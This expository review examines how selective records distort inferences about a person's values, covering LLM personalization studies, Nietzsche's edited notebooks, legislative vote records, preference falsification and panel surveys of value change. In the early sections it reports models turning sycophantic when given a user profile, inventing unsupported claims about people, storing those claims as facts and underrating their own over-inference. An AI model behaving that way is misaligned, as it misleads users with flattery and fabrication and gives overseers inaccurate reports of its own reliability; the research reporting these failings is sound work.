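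Wang and colleagues compared a profile with retrieval from past conversations. On a five-point scale of resistance to sycophancy, adding a profile lowered the score by about 2.1 points, adding retrieved conversations lowered it by about 0.6, and adding both lowered it by about 2.3. The researchers had written the past conversations so that none of them settled the question, and passages retrieved from someone's real letters might have a stronger effect. Even so, a short, general profile of a person seems to have more influence than a few particular passages.

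*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) examines which parts of a profile are useful. A *digital twin* is a language model given one real person's data and used to predict that person's answers. Ye and colleagues used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 people who each answered about 500 questions. For 100 of these people, a model turned answers into a profile with three parts, covering the person's background, how they make decisions, and their preferences and priorities. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, then predicted answers that the profile-writing model had not seen.

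The profile beat the full list of answers by 1.27 percentage points with GPT-5.4 nano and 1.19 with GPT-5.4 mini. Most of the gain came from the part on preferences and priorities, which added 1.44 and 1.22 points to a profile containing the other two parts. Letting the writer of the profile draw bolder inferences about the person produced no detectable improvement, and deleting the headings made no significant difference.

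The safer conclusion from this study is that a summary helps when it keeps the information the next question requires, rather than that a good summary records what a person values. A profile of Lund that predicted her purchases well could still omit everything relevant to where she wanted to live. The preferences in the study were things like budgets, attitudes to risk and how much someone would pay for a product, while participants' answers to a values questionnaire went into the background part. The gain also came largely from questions about prices, which made up a third of the score. When Ye and colleagues gave each of the 17 tasks equal weight, only one of the overall advantages remained statistically significant.

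Ye and colleagues also note that earlier evidence on summaries conflicts. Park and colleagues lost almost nothing by summarising their interviews, but Twin-2K-500 found that a summary of a person's answers did worse than the full set. This may be because interviews contain much repetition that a summary can drop, whereas questionnaires are already compact.

### How models fill the gaps

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measured how often models supply something plausible, rather than decline to answer, when a person's record does not settle a question. Its test, MirageBench, consists of 150 invented people, each with 15 known attributes. A model receives three facts about one of them, usually an occupation and a hobby or two, and has to write a dating profile or a letter of recommendation, plan a weekend, choose a birthday present, describe the person's apartment,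 or say what causes them the most stress.

Another model, acting as judge, decided whether each claim about the person restated the facts, extended them by one step of common sense, relied on a stereotype, or had no basis. Sun and colleagues counted the last two kinds as over-inference, even when the claim happened to match the person's hidden attributes, because the tested model had no access to those attributes. A human annotator who sorted 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels agreed with the judge about over-inference 95% of the time.

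All 12 models over-inferred, in 35% to 49% of their claims. On average, about 26% of the claims restated the facts, 10.5% relied on stereotypes and 31% had no basis. Over-inference ranged from 27% for practical requests, such as choosing a present, to 59% for describing an apartment. Some of this is due to the questions, since neither a person nor a model could describe a stranger's apartment from three facts without inventing most of it. The problem is more serious when a system stores the inventions as facts about the user. In a small pilot with two invented people, most of the models added between 5 and 15 inferred attributes to their notes in each round of conversation, and the models that added the most almost never removed any. The models had been instructed to preserve earlier notes, so the pilot shows only that this can happen.

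Models over-inferred more about characters who fitted a stereotype than about those who did not. They over-inferred 44.8% of their claims for characters such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, compared with 37.0% for characters such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. The difference appeared in all 12 models. This suggests that selection can also mislead by making a person seem more stereotypical. If an editor prints only Lund's attacks on planning boards, she resembles a familiar political type, and a model would be more likely to attribute the rest of that type's opinions to her. Including the letter about Singapore, in which a champion of independence gives up a job for her parents, would make that less likely.

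In Park and colleagues' simulations, the model also tended to complete patterns, making people's views more consistent than they really are. The average correlation between pairs of GSS questions was 0.12 in the participants' real answers, 0.36 in the model's answers when it knew only their demographics, and 0.21 when it had their interview and survey answers. The link between people's attitudes and their general political ideology was 0.26 in the real answers, 0.57 with demographics alone, and 0.38 with the fuller material. Such a model would tend to simplify someone like Lund, who attacks planning boards in print but wants somebody to stop her neighbour's barn.

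Models also have a default answer, which they give when they know nothing about the person. Park and colleagues identified it by running the prompt with no personal material. With demographics alone, the simulations agreed with the default 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, they agreed with the default 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. Yun and colleagues found a tilt towards self-direction. If that is typical, a model would make up for Lund's missing letters with more of the independence already in her essays, so the gap in the record and the model's bias would both push the inference towards independence.

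### Why two large studies disagree

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against the usefulness of long personal histories. The researchers used the Twin-2K-500 histories, which run to about 128,000 characters per person and cover personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and common errors of judgement. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy, luxury goods and the sharing of misinformation, and compared 164 outcomes with their digital twins' predictions.

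| Material about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (model only) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full history | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of answers to 14 demographic facts did not detectably improve results on the accuracy measure. Park and colleagues found that an interview or a survey history added nine percentage points. But the two studies measured different things and asked about different subjects.

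Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses. Their accuracy score is one minus the average error divided by the length of the scale, so a prediction of 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. This measure can hide how well a twin distinguishes between people. Suppose four people answer 3, 4, 4 and 5. One twin predicts 4 for everybody, and another predicts 2, 4, 4 and 6. Both are wrong by one point for two of the four people, so both score 0.92, but only the second twin puts the people in the right order. The correlation captures this difference, and it was higher with the full history than with demographics, though an average of 0.197 is still weak.

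Park and colleagues report much higher correlations, such as 0.83 for personality when the model had the interview. Peng and colleagues point out that this figure is calculated across different questions within one person. A model can score well on it by predicting that everyone will rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, as most people do, without using any information about the individual. The other kind of correlation is calculated across people, one trait at a time, and measures how well the model predicts who has more of that trait. By that measure, the interview simulations scored 0.56. For the money games, the correlation fell from 0.48 to 0.11.

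In the games, as in the study by Peng and colleagues, some personal material helped a model tell people apart without bringing its predictions closer to their answers on average. The correlation across people, game by game, rose from 0.04 with demographics to 0.11 with the interview, but the average error did not improve, at 0.27 of the scale with demographics and 0.28 with the interview.

The measure cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the nine-point gain on the GSS comes from counting exact matches with each person's answers. The topics explain more of it. A two-hour interview about someone's life covers many of the facts that the GSS asks about, and one GSS answer often helps predict another. When predicting a person's view of sex before marriage, for instance, the model was given their view of sex between young teenagers. For the money games, Claude Opus 5.5 found a basis for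 predicting the person's choice in only 5.5% of cases. The histories that Peng and colleagues used also differed greatly in topic from their new questions, since more than half the items came from personality tests. Park and colleagues similarly warn that an interview about fashion would not be worth conducting if the task concerned exercise.

It is less likely that interviews are simply better than questionnaires, because Park and colleagues found them almost equally accurate. The choice of model doesn't account for the gain either. Park and colleagues originally used GPT-4o, an older model that was less accurate throughout, and the interview improved its predictions by about the same amount. However, they gave the model only five demographic facts as a baseline, while the facts used by Peng and colleagues included religion, attendance at services, marital status and employment. Some of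 what the interview added in the study by Park and colleagues was therefore already in the baseline used by Peng and colleagues.

The more favourable study also warrants caution. Peng and colleagues objected that outsiders could not check how far the interviews overlapped with the test questions. The current version partly addresses that objection by dropping the 27 near-duplicates, which lowered the interview's accuracy from 72.4% to 69.4%. Three of the researchers, including Park, have founded a company that develops such simulations. They designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

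The failure on the money games may matter more than the success on the survey for inferring values from a record. The games involved sharing, trusting and cooperating with real money, and a two-hour interview about a person's life did little to predict how generous that person would be. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show the values people express but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. A model conditioned on Lund's essays could learn how she wrote about independence and still predict poorly what she would give up for it.

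### Whether models allow for how a sample arose

Fiedler describes people as naive statisticians. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024), Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter similarly argue that language models process the information they are given without monitoring where it came from or whether it is valid. As one symptom, they describe how repeating a claim makes it more influential, even when the repetitions add no new evidence. On this view, a model that reads ten essays that one editor commissioned from Lund would treat them as ten separate signs of what Lund valued.

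The argument is theoretical, and the studies of interviews, profiles and survey histories do not test it directly because they change the sample and observe the answers. A direct test would keep the sample the same and change the explanation of how it arose, as the flood-wall example does. A model's estimate from the five favourable statements should be much lower when it is told that the editor or the advocate chose them than when it is told that the clerk drew them at random. If the estimate hardly changed, the model would be showing the kind of selection neglect found in people. A model might state the correct principle when asked about selection but ignore it when writing in Lund's name, so the test would have to cover both.

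The nearest evidence concerns whether models can recognise their own unsupported claims. After each MirageBench task, Sun and colleagues asked the model to sort its own claims into the same four groups. Each model was moderately good at ranking its unsupported claims above its supported ones, with scores between 0.58 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the models badly underestimated how many of their claims were unsupported. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, classed 13% of its claims as over-inference, while the judge classed 48.7% that way. Models that reported the least over-inference tended to commit the most, although with only 12 models this could be chance. The audit also tests only whether a claim goes beyond the three facts, so a model could pass it perfectly without considering why it had received those three.

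A reminder helps models somewhat, as it helped Enke's participants. Wang and colleagues had models consider whether the question required the profile and past conversations before answering it. The reminder worked well against irrelevant personal details. On a scale where 100 means that no such details appear, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 15.6 to 91.0. It worked less well against sycophancy, for which GPT-5.4 Mini scored 99.5 with no personal material, 20.3 with the profile and conversations, and 48.0 after the reminder. It seems easier to stop a model from mentioning a detail than to stop the detail from influencing its answer.

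Asking the same question repeatedly does not expose the problem either. When Park and colleagues ran their interview simulations twice for 200 people, the two runs gave the same GSS answer 96% of the time, while the people repeated their own answers after two weeks only 80% of the time. GPT-4o was much less consistent, so this depends on the model. With a consistent model, a relative who put only Lund's magazine essays in the prompt could ask a hundred times where she would want to live and get nearly the same reply each time. The replies would agree because they were all based on the same essays, so their agreement would not indicate what was in the letters.

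## Selection in the archives of real people

In most of the experiments, researchers selected the material themselves and knew exactly what they had left out. In real archives, relatives, party leaders and the writers themselves selected what to keep, often for their own reasons. Later readers could measure the resulting distortion only when somebody had preserved the omitted material.

### Nietzsche's notebooks

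Friedrich Nietzsche filled small notebooks with philosophical notes for much of his adult life. The philosopher Stephen Hicks recounts that in the mid-1880s Nietzsche wrote and reworked notes for a major work, then left it unfinished and turned to a few short books. After Nietzsche's mental collapse in 1889, his sister, Elisabeth Förster-Nietzsche, took control of his papers. She and his friend Heinrich Köselitz published a selection of the notes as *The Will to Power* in 1901 and a much larger version in 1906.

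The compilers arranged the notes by topic, following one of several outlines that Nietzsche had drafted. Notes written years apart appeared side by side, like steps in one argument, and readers could not easily tell which ideas Nietzsche later published and which he dropped. Many believed the book set out his philosophical system in its final form. Förster-Nietzsche held anti-Semitic views, and a generation later the Nazi philosopher Alfred Baeumler treated the book as a forerunner of National Socialist thought.

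The notebooks survived, so scholars could compare them with the book. Two Italians, Giorgio Colli and Mazzino Montinari, began a new edition in the 1960s that printed the notes from the manuscripts in chronological order. One scholar, in an endorsement that the bookseller Woodslane reproduces, wrote that people began to realise only after the Second World War how much others had tampered with and jumbled the notebooks. Montinari also checked the book against 374 notes that Nietzsche had numbered in 1888 for the plan the book claimed to carry out. The compilers had left out 104 of these and had cut or altered about half of the rest.

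The correction took a long time to reach English readers. *Writings from the late notebooks* (Nietzsche, 2003), which Rüdiger Bittner edited from the Colli–Montinari text, included many notes that had never appeared in English. Its publisher called the sister's compilation, *The Will to Power*, inaccurate and misleading, and said it had dominated English-language discussion of Nietzsche's later thought. The publisher of Walter Kaufmann's translation of *The Will to Power* agrees that the book is not a system but defends it as a selection by topic that lets readers look up what Nietzsche wrote on a subject. Readers can fairly use it that way, as long as they don't take the arrangement as evidence of what mattered most to him.

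Colli and Montinari restored the wording and order of Nietzsche's notes, but no edition can settle how much weight an unpublished note deserves. Nietzsche may have kept a thought private because it was too candid to print, or because he had tried it out and decided it was wrong.

### One doctrine from a lifetime of texts

An interpreter can also turn scattered writings into a system without altering a word. Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, called this the "mythology of coherence". A historian who assumes that a writer had one fundamental doctrine will explain away whatever conflicts with it. Skinner points out that the simplest explanation of an apparent contradiction is that the writer contradicted himself. John Locke's earliest political writings, for example, defended a markedly authoritarian position, yet historians went on calling him a liberal,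 a label that at best fits the views he held in his fifties.

According to *The New York Review of Books*, Howard Warrender, one of the scholars who made Thomas Hobbes out to be a Christian moralist, reread *Leviathan* "until its argument assumed some coherence". A reader who stops only at that point can never discover that the argument is incoherent.

Skinner wants historians to ask what an author could have meant to communicate when writing at a particular time for a particular audience. A historian using this approach would read each of Lund's essays as a contribution to a dispute among the magazine's readers, and only then ask what it shows about her. Skinner allows that some writers, perhaps including Hobbes, did construct a coherent system.

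In *Mind and Method in the History of Ideas*, the political theorist Mark Bevir (1997) argues that historians should still look for coherence, and that Skinner treats beliefs as if they were intentions. A writer can pursue different aims in different books without being irrational, just as someone can want chocolate one day and not the next. But a person who believes that chocolate is bad for the teeth, and later denies it, needs a reason for the change. Hobbes defended obedience to the state on grounds of self-interest in *Leviathan* and developed religious arguments for it in later works. On Bevir's view, a historian should ask how the two fitted together in Hobbes's mind, and the books' different purposes are not a sufficient answer.

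Bevir argues that historians should presume, until the evidence shows otherwise, that a person's beliefs are consistent and stay the same unless something gives the person a reason to change them. He accepts that in practice his disagreement with Skinner is a matter of degree. He also lets historians infer beliefs that a writer never recorded. If a writer held that people need social stability to flourish and that anarchism always destroys it, a historian may conclude that the writer thought anarchism was bad, even if no text says so.

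That defence is weaker for values than for beliefs. Schwartz defines values as goals, which makes them more like Bevir's desires, and Bevir grants that desires can change without any reason. Filling gaps in a record is also risky when someone chose what to keep, because a historian, like a language model, may fill them with more of the same.

Bevir's presumption is still useful. If Lund seems to change after 2000, it gives a reader cause to look for a reason, such as her parents' declining health. If no reason turns up, the reader has some grounds to suspect that only her audience changed.

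### Which votes leave a record

Political scientists estimate legislators' positions from who votes with whom. In a common model, each legislator *i* has a position on a left–right scale, θᵢ, called an ideal point. The chance that this legislator votes for bill *j* is:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βⱼθᵢ − αⱼ)))

Here αⱼ is higher for bills that attract less support overall, and βⱼ measures how sharply the bill divides the two ends of the scale. If β is 2 and α is 0, a legislator at 1 votes yes 88% of the time and one at −1 does so 12% of the time. A program searches for the positions and bill values that make the recorded votes most probable. Researchers use similar models to follow judges over their careers. For speeches, they often count words instead and place speakers who favour the same distinctive words close together on the scale.

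These estimates can use only recorded votes. *Roll-Call Vote Selection* (Ainsley, Carrubba and colleagues, 2020) covers the rules of 145 legislative chambers in 105 countries. In 72% of them, the usual way of voting leaves no public record of how each member voted, and only 12% always keep one. Members can often demand a recorded vote, but they rarely do. In the Dutch lower house, a single member can ask for one, yet the house recorded 96 of its 18,594 votes between 2008 and 2015. Across 15 chambers for which the researchers could count all votes, the average share recorded was 12%.

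The effect on the estimates depends on why members request a recorded vote. Ainsley and colleagues model parties that want to look more united than their rivals. Suppose two parties have 50 members each. On one motion, 48 members of the first party and 30 of the second vote with their own side, so the first party gains from recording the vote. On another motion, both parties split 40 to 10, so neither gains. If only the first vote is recorded, the first party looks 96% united, although its average over the two votes is 88%.

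The researchers simulated chambers of 100 members who considered 1,000 possible motions, always voted sincerely and could easily demand a recorded vote. At the standard setting, a party demanded one only if it expected to look at least ten percentage points more united than the other side, and on average 28% to 36% of votes were recorded. Even so, estimates of members' positions and party unity from the recorded votes were unreliable. Reliability depended on the share of votes recorded rather than the total number, so even thousands of recorded votes can give a misleading picture of a chamber.

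Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, political scientists whose methods many of these studies use, called the selection problem "logically correct but empirically irrelevant" for the US Congress, because its recorded votes are so varied. That may be right for Congress, but it is a poor guide to chambers that record only one vote in a hundred.

### The same politicians on and off the record

Swiss voting records allow a rare comparison between how politicians vote in public and how they vote when few people can check. From 1994, an electronic system in the lower house recorded every member's vote, but parliament automatically published the records only for certain kinds of votes, such as final votes on bills, and for others when 30 members asked. For *Selection Effects in Roll Call Votes* (2006), Hug obtained the confidential data for all votes from 1995 to 2003. Hug later found that parties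 were more united in the automatically published votes than in the unpublished ones, according to *Transparency in Parliamentary Voting* (Benesch, Bütler and Hofer, 2015).

That difference could have two causes. Members may have followed their party because others could see their votes. Or the published votes may have been less divisive to begin with, since members have often settled their disagreements by the final vote on a bill.

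Benesch and colleagues separated the two using a reform in the upper house. Until the end of 2013 its 46 members voted by raising their hands, and anyone who wanted to know how a member had voted had to search through online video. Even the official totals could be wrong. In late 2012 Politnetz, an independent organisation that filmed the votes, found that a bill on snakeskin imports that had officially failed by one vote had passed by 19 to 17. In 2014 the chamber switched to electronic voting and began publishing members' individual final votes online.

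The researchers recovered the earlier votes from the videos and compared almost 300 final votes from before and after the switch. They used the lower house, which had voted on the same texts under unchanged rules, to estimate what would have happened without the reform. Once their votes were easy to look up, members of the upper house became 2.9 percentage points less likely to break with their party. The reform came halfway through a term, so the members were the same people, and their convictions are unlikely to have changed at just that moment. The effect was strongest in the largest parties on the left and the right.

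The figure probably understates the difference between public and private behaviour, because anyone willing to watch the video could already see the earlier votes, and Swiss parties are usually united in final votes. The figure is also a net effect, because some voters may have pushed members to defy their party while party leaders pushed them to conform.

### Absence and silence in parliament

A legislator can also avoid leaving a record by not voting. *Collective contributions to polarized voting* (2025) puts the average US senator's absences at 5% to 10% of recorded votes. The range is much wider in state legislatures. *Compensation, Opportunity, and Information* (Fortunato and Provins, 2017) reports that in the 1999–2000 session, members of Alabama's lower house took no position on over 24% of recorded votes, compared with less than 1% in Wisconsin's.

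Standard models treat these gaps as missing at random. Suppose a legislator agrees with her party on 70 of 100 similar bills and disagrees on 30, but skips the votes on 20 of those 30 to avoid a quarrel. Her recorded votes are then with the party 70 times out of 80, or 87.5%. If β is 1 and α is 0 for every bill, and higher positions mean closer agreement with the party, the model places her at 1.95 when her true position is 0.85.

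Having less data also makes an estimate less precise, but this effect is easier to handle. *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma identity* (2026) simulated votes for 395 members of the US Congress on 1,455 bills, keeping the gaps from the real voting record. Among members with similar positions, those who had missed more votes had larger standard errors. But because the gaps came from the real record and the votes were simulated, a member's absence did not depend on how that member would have voted in the simulation. A standard error of this kind reflects how many votes someone missed, but does not show whether they skipped the awkward ones.

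A researcher has to model strategic absence to correct for it. Rosas and Shomer (2008), in *Models of Nonresponse in Legislative Politics*, extended the standard model to estimate voting and abstention together, and applied it to Argentina's congress of 1993–1995, among other data. Rosas, Shomer and Haptonstahl (2015), in *No News is News*, added that legislators answer to competing principals, such as a party leader and the voters at home. When the two want different things, staying away offends neither very much. A member's absences from such votes are therefore evidence about the member's position.

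Rosas and colleagues found that this can improve the estimates considerably when the assumption about absences is right. They also warned that a better fit to the data does not show which assumption is right, because the votes needed to settle that were never cast. A researcher has to know how the particular legislature works, as a reader of Lund's letters would have to know her sister.

Speeches can reveal more than votes, which allow only yes, no or abstention. Proksch and Slapin, in *The Politics of Parliamentary Debate*, point out that leaders also press members hardest on votes, because a lost vote can bring down a government. But speaking time is scarce, and leaders often decide who gets it. They have more reason to restrict it where elections depend on the party's image, as in Germany, than where members win votes through their own reputations, as in the United Kingdom. In the German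 Bundestag, according to *Parliamentary rules, party norms, and legislative speech*, leaders screen speakers and often refuse time to rebels.

Proksch and Slapin (2012) tested a theory of parliamentary debate on German and British speeches. They conclude in *Institutional Foundations of Legislative Speech* that in some systems members get less speaking time the further their views are from the leadership's. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of Proksch's EU-funded project similarly reports that leaders are more likely to speak in Germany than in the UK, and dissidents are less likely to. Suppose ten members of a party hold positions from 1 to 10, the leader is at 5, and only members within two places of the leader may speak. The speeches then run from 3 to 7, and the party seems less than half as divided as it is. A member's silence in the Bundestag is therefore weak evidence of agreement with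 the leadership, and somewhat stronger evidence at Westminster, where rebels can usually speak.

### What people post

People don't have to ask a party leader for speaking time to post online, but a small minority still writes most of the posts. In 2019 Pew Research Center found that the most active tenth of American adults on Twitter wrote about 80% of tweets by American adults. Researchers who need long records to test a method will therefore study people who post unusually often. Giving more weight to quiet users would correct for who posts, but it would not recover what users leave out of their posts.

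Some people go further and say things they don't believe. The economist Timur Kuran calls misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure *preference falsification*. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he describes how people choosing a public position weigh its effect on the outcome, how others will treat them for it, and the satisfaction of speaking honestly. One person's position rarely changes the outcome, so concern for reputation can easily outweigh the wish to be honest. Since everyone hears only what others say in public, an unpopular policy can seem to have broad support until a few people speak up and the rest follow. Kuran used this account to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

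Falsification can mislead a reader even when the record is complete. If Lund falsely praises the flood wall to please her neighbours, a reader who recovered every missing post would still count her praise as support. If she said nothing about the wall instead, a careful reader might notice the gap.

To measure falsification, researchers need public and private statements by the same people on the same subject, but they seldom have both. Das and Kramer did not collect the text of the Facebook posts that users held back, and Wang and colleagues had no private record against which to check people's reports of amplifying their opinions. The Swiss votes are better evidence because other people observed the behaviour in both conditions, though ordinary users have no party leadership to fear. Private letters are also imperfect evidence, because the writer may want to please the recipient.

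### Scoring values automatically

Researchers used to measure values in large amounts of text by using dictionaries to count words linked to each value. This goes wrong when, for example, a schoolboy writes that his friend's goal is to become a pilot, and the word "goal" adds to the boy's own score for self-direction. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proposes Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), which uses language models instead.

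GPV first divides a text into segments, and a language model rewrites each one as "perceptions", short statements that make sense by themselves and show how the writer sees something. If the boy writes that he handed some money he had found to a police officer, the model might produce "Acting generously by giving found money to a police officer". A second model, trained for the purpose, judges whether a perception is relevant to a given value and whether it supports or opposes that value. For each relevant perception that takes a side, the score is:

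*w* = P(support) − P(oppose)

The score runs from −1 to 1. GPV then averages the scores for each value over everything the person wrote, leaving out irrelevant or neutral perceptions.

That average measures how consistently someone supports a value when it comes up, not how often it comes up. If 80 of Lund's essays each support self-direction with a score of 0.9, and one letter supports tradition with a score of 0.9, the two values get the same average. The average is therefore weak evidence of how Lund ranked her values. But it would not change if a fire destroyed half of the essays at random.

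In a test on 200 questionnaire items, the second model judged relevance correctly 90.0% of the time and direction 91.5% of the time, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo. Ye, Xie and colleagues then applied GPV to 791 blogs to see whether it worked for whole people. Of 48,888 scores for single perceptions, 86.6% agreed with the same blogger's overall result, which the researchers take as a sign of stability. But most values had average scores between about 0.6 and 0.8, so nearly everybody supported them most of the time, and one blogger's perceptions would often have agreed with another blogger's overall result too.

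The researchers also compared GPV with an established dictionary. For Schwartz's four broad groups of values, the correlations between the two methods' scores for the same group ranged from 0.04 to 0.09, which the researchers describe as weak but in the expected direction. The two methods' scores for individuals were therefore barely related, and the comparison cannot show which method is right. Women scored higher than men on benevolence on average (0.75 against 0.69) and men higher on self-direction (0.78 against 0.75), as earlier questionnaire research would predict, but a method can reproduce such averages and still misjudge most individuals.

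None of these tests compared a blogger's scores with the same person's private writing or answers to a values questionnaire. The blogs mostly covered everyday subjects and rarely controversial ones, where people have more reason to hold back or exaggerate. GPV could therefore score every sentence of Lund's essays correctly and still measure only the values she showed the magazine's readers.

### What archives and experiments can each establish

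An experimenter such as Enke knows the right answer and can randomly assign people to conditions to find out what causes an error. Nobody has Nietzsche's complete thoughts to compare with his notebooks, and the bloggers whom GPV scored were not a random sample of people who write.

Experiments can't show how strong selection is outside the laboratory, because the experimenter chooses the selection rule, as Enke did when he hid numbers. Researchers had to count records in archives to learn that the Dutch lower house leaves more than 99% of its votes unrecorded, or that Nietzsche's editors dropped more than a quarter of the notes he had marked for use. Archives also contain behaviour with real consequences that a researcher could not ethically arrange, such as a vote that could end a career.

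The Swiss reform combined some of the strengths of both, because the rule changed for one chamber but not the other while the same people kept voting. A social network could create a similar comparison for everyday writing by making randomly chosen users' posts visible only to friends and leaving everyone else's public.

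## Surveys of how far values change over a lifetime

Like the Swiss comparison, panel surveys follow the same people over time, asking them the same questions every few years. They show how often adults go through changes such as coming to care less about independence and more about their town, and how large those changes are, but they cannot show whether Lund changed in this way. This helps a reader judge how much to infer about Lund in 2024 from an essay she wrote in 1985.

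### Age, generation and events

Suppose a survey taken in a single year finds that 70-year-olds care more about tradition than 30-year-olds do. People may come to value tradition more as they age, or the older generation may have valued it more all their lives. The survey alone can't show which explanation is right. Researchers could test this by questioning the same people again ten years later, because scores should rise if the first explanation is right and stay level if the second is.

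Following people over time leaves some ambiguity, because events can affect everyone at once. If a recession makes a whole country more anxious about security, a panel that spans it will seem to show people growing more cautious with age. Vaisey (2023), in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, points out that researchers want to separate three effects (age, current events and shared early experience) but have only two independent variables, because a person's age is the survey year minus the birth year. If scores for tradition rise by 0.1 with each decade of age, the same data could arise if age had no effect, each calendar decade raised everyone's score by 0.1, and people born a decade later started 0.1 lower.

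Two studies of the same Dutch panel disagree about why old and young people hold different values. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, sorted people into four generations and concluded that the differences come mainly from generation. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, used ten birth groups and a different statistical model, found broadly similar differences, and attributed them mostly to age. These data can't rule out either explanation. But the studies mostly agree on how much the same individuals changed, which matters more to someone reading one person's papers.

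### Changes in the average and changes in rank

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal score 2, 3 and 4 for tradition at age 30, and 3, 4 and 5 at 60. The average has risen by a point, but Ann still cares about tradition least and Cal most. A reader who knows the general trend can estimate Ann's current score by adding a point to the one inferred from her old texts. If they score 4, 3 and 2 at 60 instead, the average is the same as it was at 30, but Ann and Cal have changed places, and a reader who relied on their old texts would misjudge them both. Researchers measure how far people keep their order with a rank-order correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same position and about 0 if the earlier order does not predict the later one.

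Both kinds of change can be large over a long enough period. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) measured Americans' personality traits 50 years apart. The average shift was half a standard deviation, and the rank-order correlation was only .31 even after a correction for measurement error. Traits are not values, though, and the German and Dutch studies of values below cover at most 26 years.

Neither measure shows whether a person's priorities stayed in the same order, which matters most here because Schwartz characterises people by how they rank their values. Leijen and colleagues compared each person's rankings of nine values in 2008 and 2020. The average correlation was .61, and it was higher for baby boomers (.64) than for millennials (.48), who were mostly in their late teens or twenties when the study began. For a quarter of participants it was below .47, so assuming stability would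 be roughly right for most people but badly wrong for some.

### The German and Dutch panels

Schwartz's ten values fall into four broad groups. Conservation (security, conformity and tradition) opposes openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism), and self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism) opposes self-enhancement (power and achievement). *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) tracks all four groups of values in two German panels. One followed 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years. The other covered 7,833 people from the general population over 26 years, though only 22% of them gave answers spanning the whole period.

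The table gives the estimated change in standard deviations of people's scores at the start of each panel.

| Values | Activists, from about 28 to 46 | General population without higher education, from about 21 to 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | +0.38 | +0.56 |
| Openness to change | 0, after a dip in their thirties | −0.73 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.15 | −0.73 |
| Self-transcendence | +0.19 | +0.31 |

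These averages fit the popular idea that people settle down, and the general population changed most between their mid-twenties and mid-thirties. But the general survey measured conservation by asking how much people wanted a happy partnership and children, so a rise between 21 and 45 may reflect starting a family more than a growing respect for tradition. The activists answered questions about social order, politeness and tradition, which are closer to what Schwartz meant by conservation, but they were volunteers who stayed with a study for decades.

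Over 40% of the variation in activists' scores came from individuals answering differently in different years. Steady personal trends accounted for only about 3% to 5.5%, so most of these changes were fluctuations with no consistent direction.

The Dutch results are similar. Leijen and colleagues analysed the 1,599 people who answered all seven surveys over 12 years. The average rank-order correlation for a value was .53 after one year and .44 after twelve. If all the first-year shifts had lasted, and similar shifts had followed every year, the correlation would have dropped below .2. Most of the disagreement between a person's answers therefore appears within a year, and the disagreement grows slowly after that, as it would if the answers contained a lot of temporary noise and a little lasting change.

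People who stay in a panel for 12 years may be unusual, so Smallenbroek and Stanciu included all 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 who had answered the values questions at least once during an 11-year period. The average person's rating of universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year, or about 0.23 over the whole period. Ratings of stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015 standard deviations a year. Average ratings of conformity, benevolence and self-direction did not change significantly, although benevolence and conformity tended to rise among younger people and fall among older ones.

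Stability also depends on how much a value matters to the person. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024), 2,875 Australians chose the most and least important values from sets of five, then repeated the task two years later. The researchers estimated each value's stability at different levels of importance. For tradition, stability was .37 near the bottom of the importance range and .90 near the top. Seventeen of the 20 values followed this pattern in the researchers' comparison with ordinary correlations. The clearest exception was caring for people close to oneself, whose stability was .50 at both ends, perhaps because everyone faces social pressure to act on it whatever their own priorities.

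An old text in which Lund defends something she cared about strongly is therefore probably a better guide to her later views than one about something she cared about slightly. But the finding covers only two years, and more than half of the original participants had dropped out. It is also less useful for judging her devotion to her parents, which is a form of benevolence.

### A test for lasting change

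Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, devised a way to tell temporary movement from lasting change. They start from two models of how someone answers the same question over the years. In the *active updating* model, each answer builds on the last:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + νₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the person's answer in survey *t* and νₜ is whatever has influenced them since the previous one. Any change persists until something else alters it. In the *settled dispositions* model, every answer starts from a fixed tendency, *U*, which the person acquired before the surveys began:

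*y*ₜ = *U* + νₜ

Now νₜ affects a single answer and then disappears, like a mood or a story in that week's news.

Three surveys are enough to compare the models. Suppose Lund answers 2 and then 4 on a five-point scale. If she updates, the best guess for her third answer is 4, and her first answer adds nothing. If she has a settled disposition, the two answers are equally good clues to it, so the best guess is their average, 3. Kiley and Vaisey combine both possibilities in one equation:

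E(*y*₃) = α + φβ*y*₂ + (1 − φ)β*y*₁

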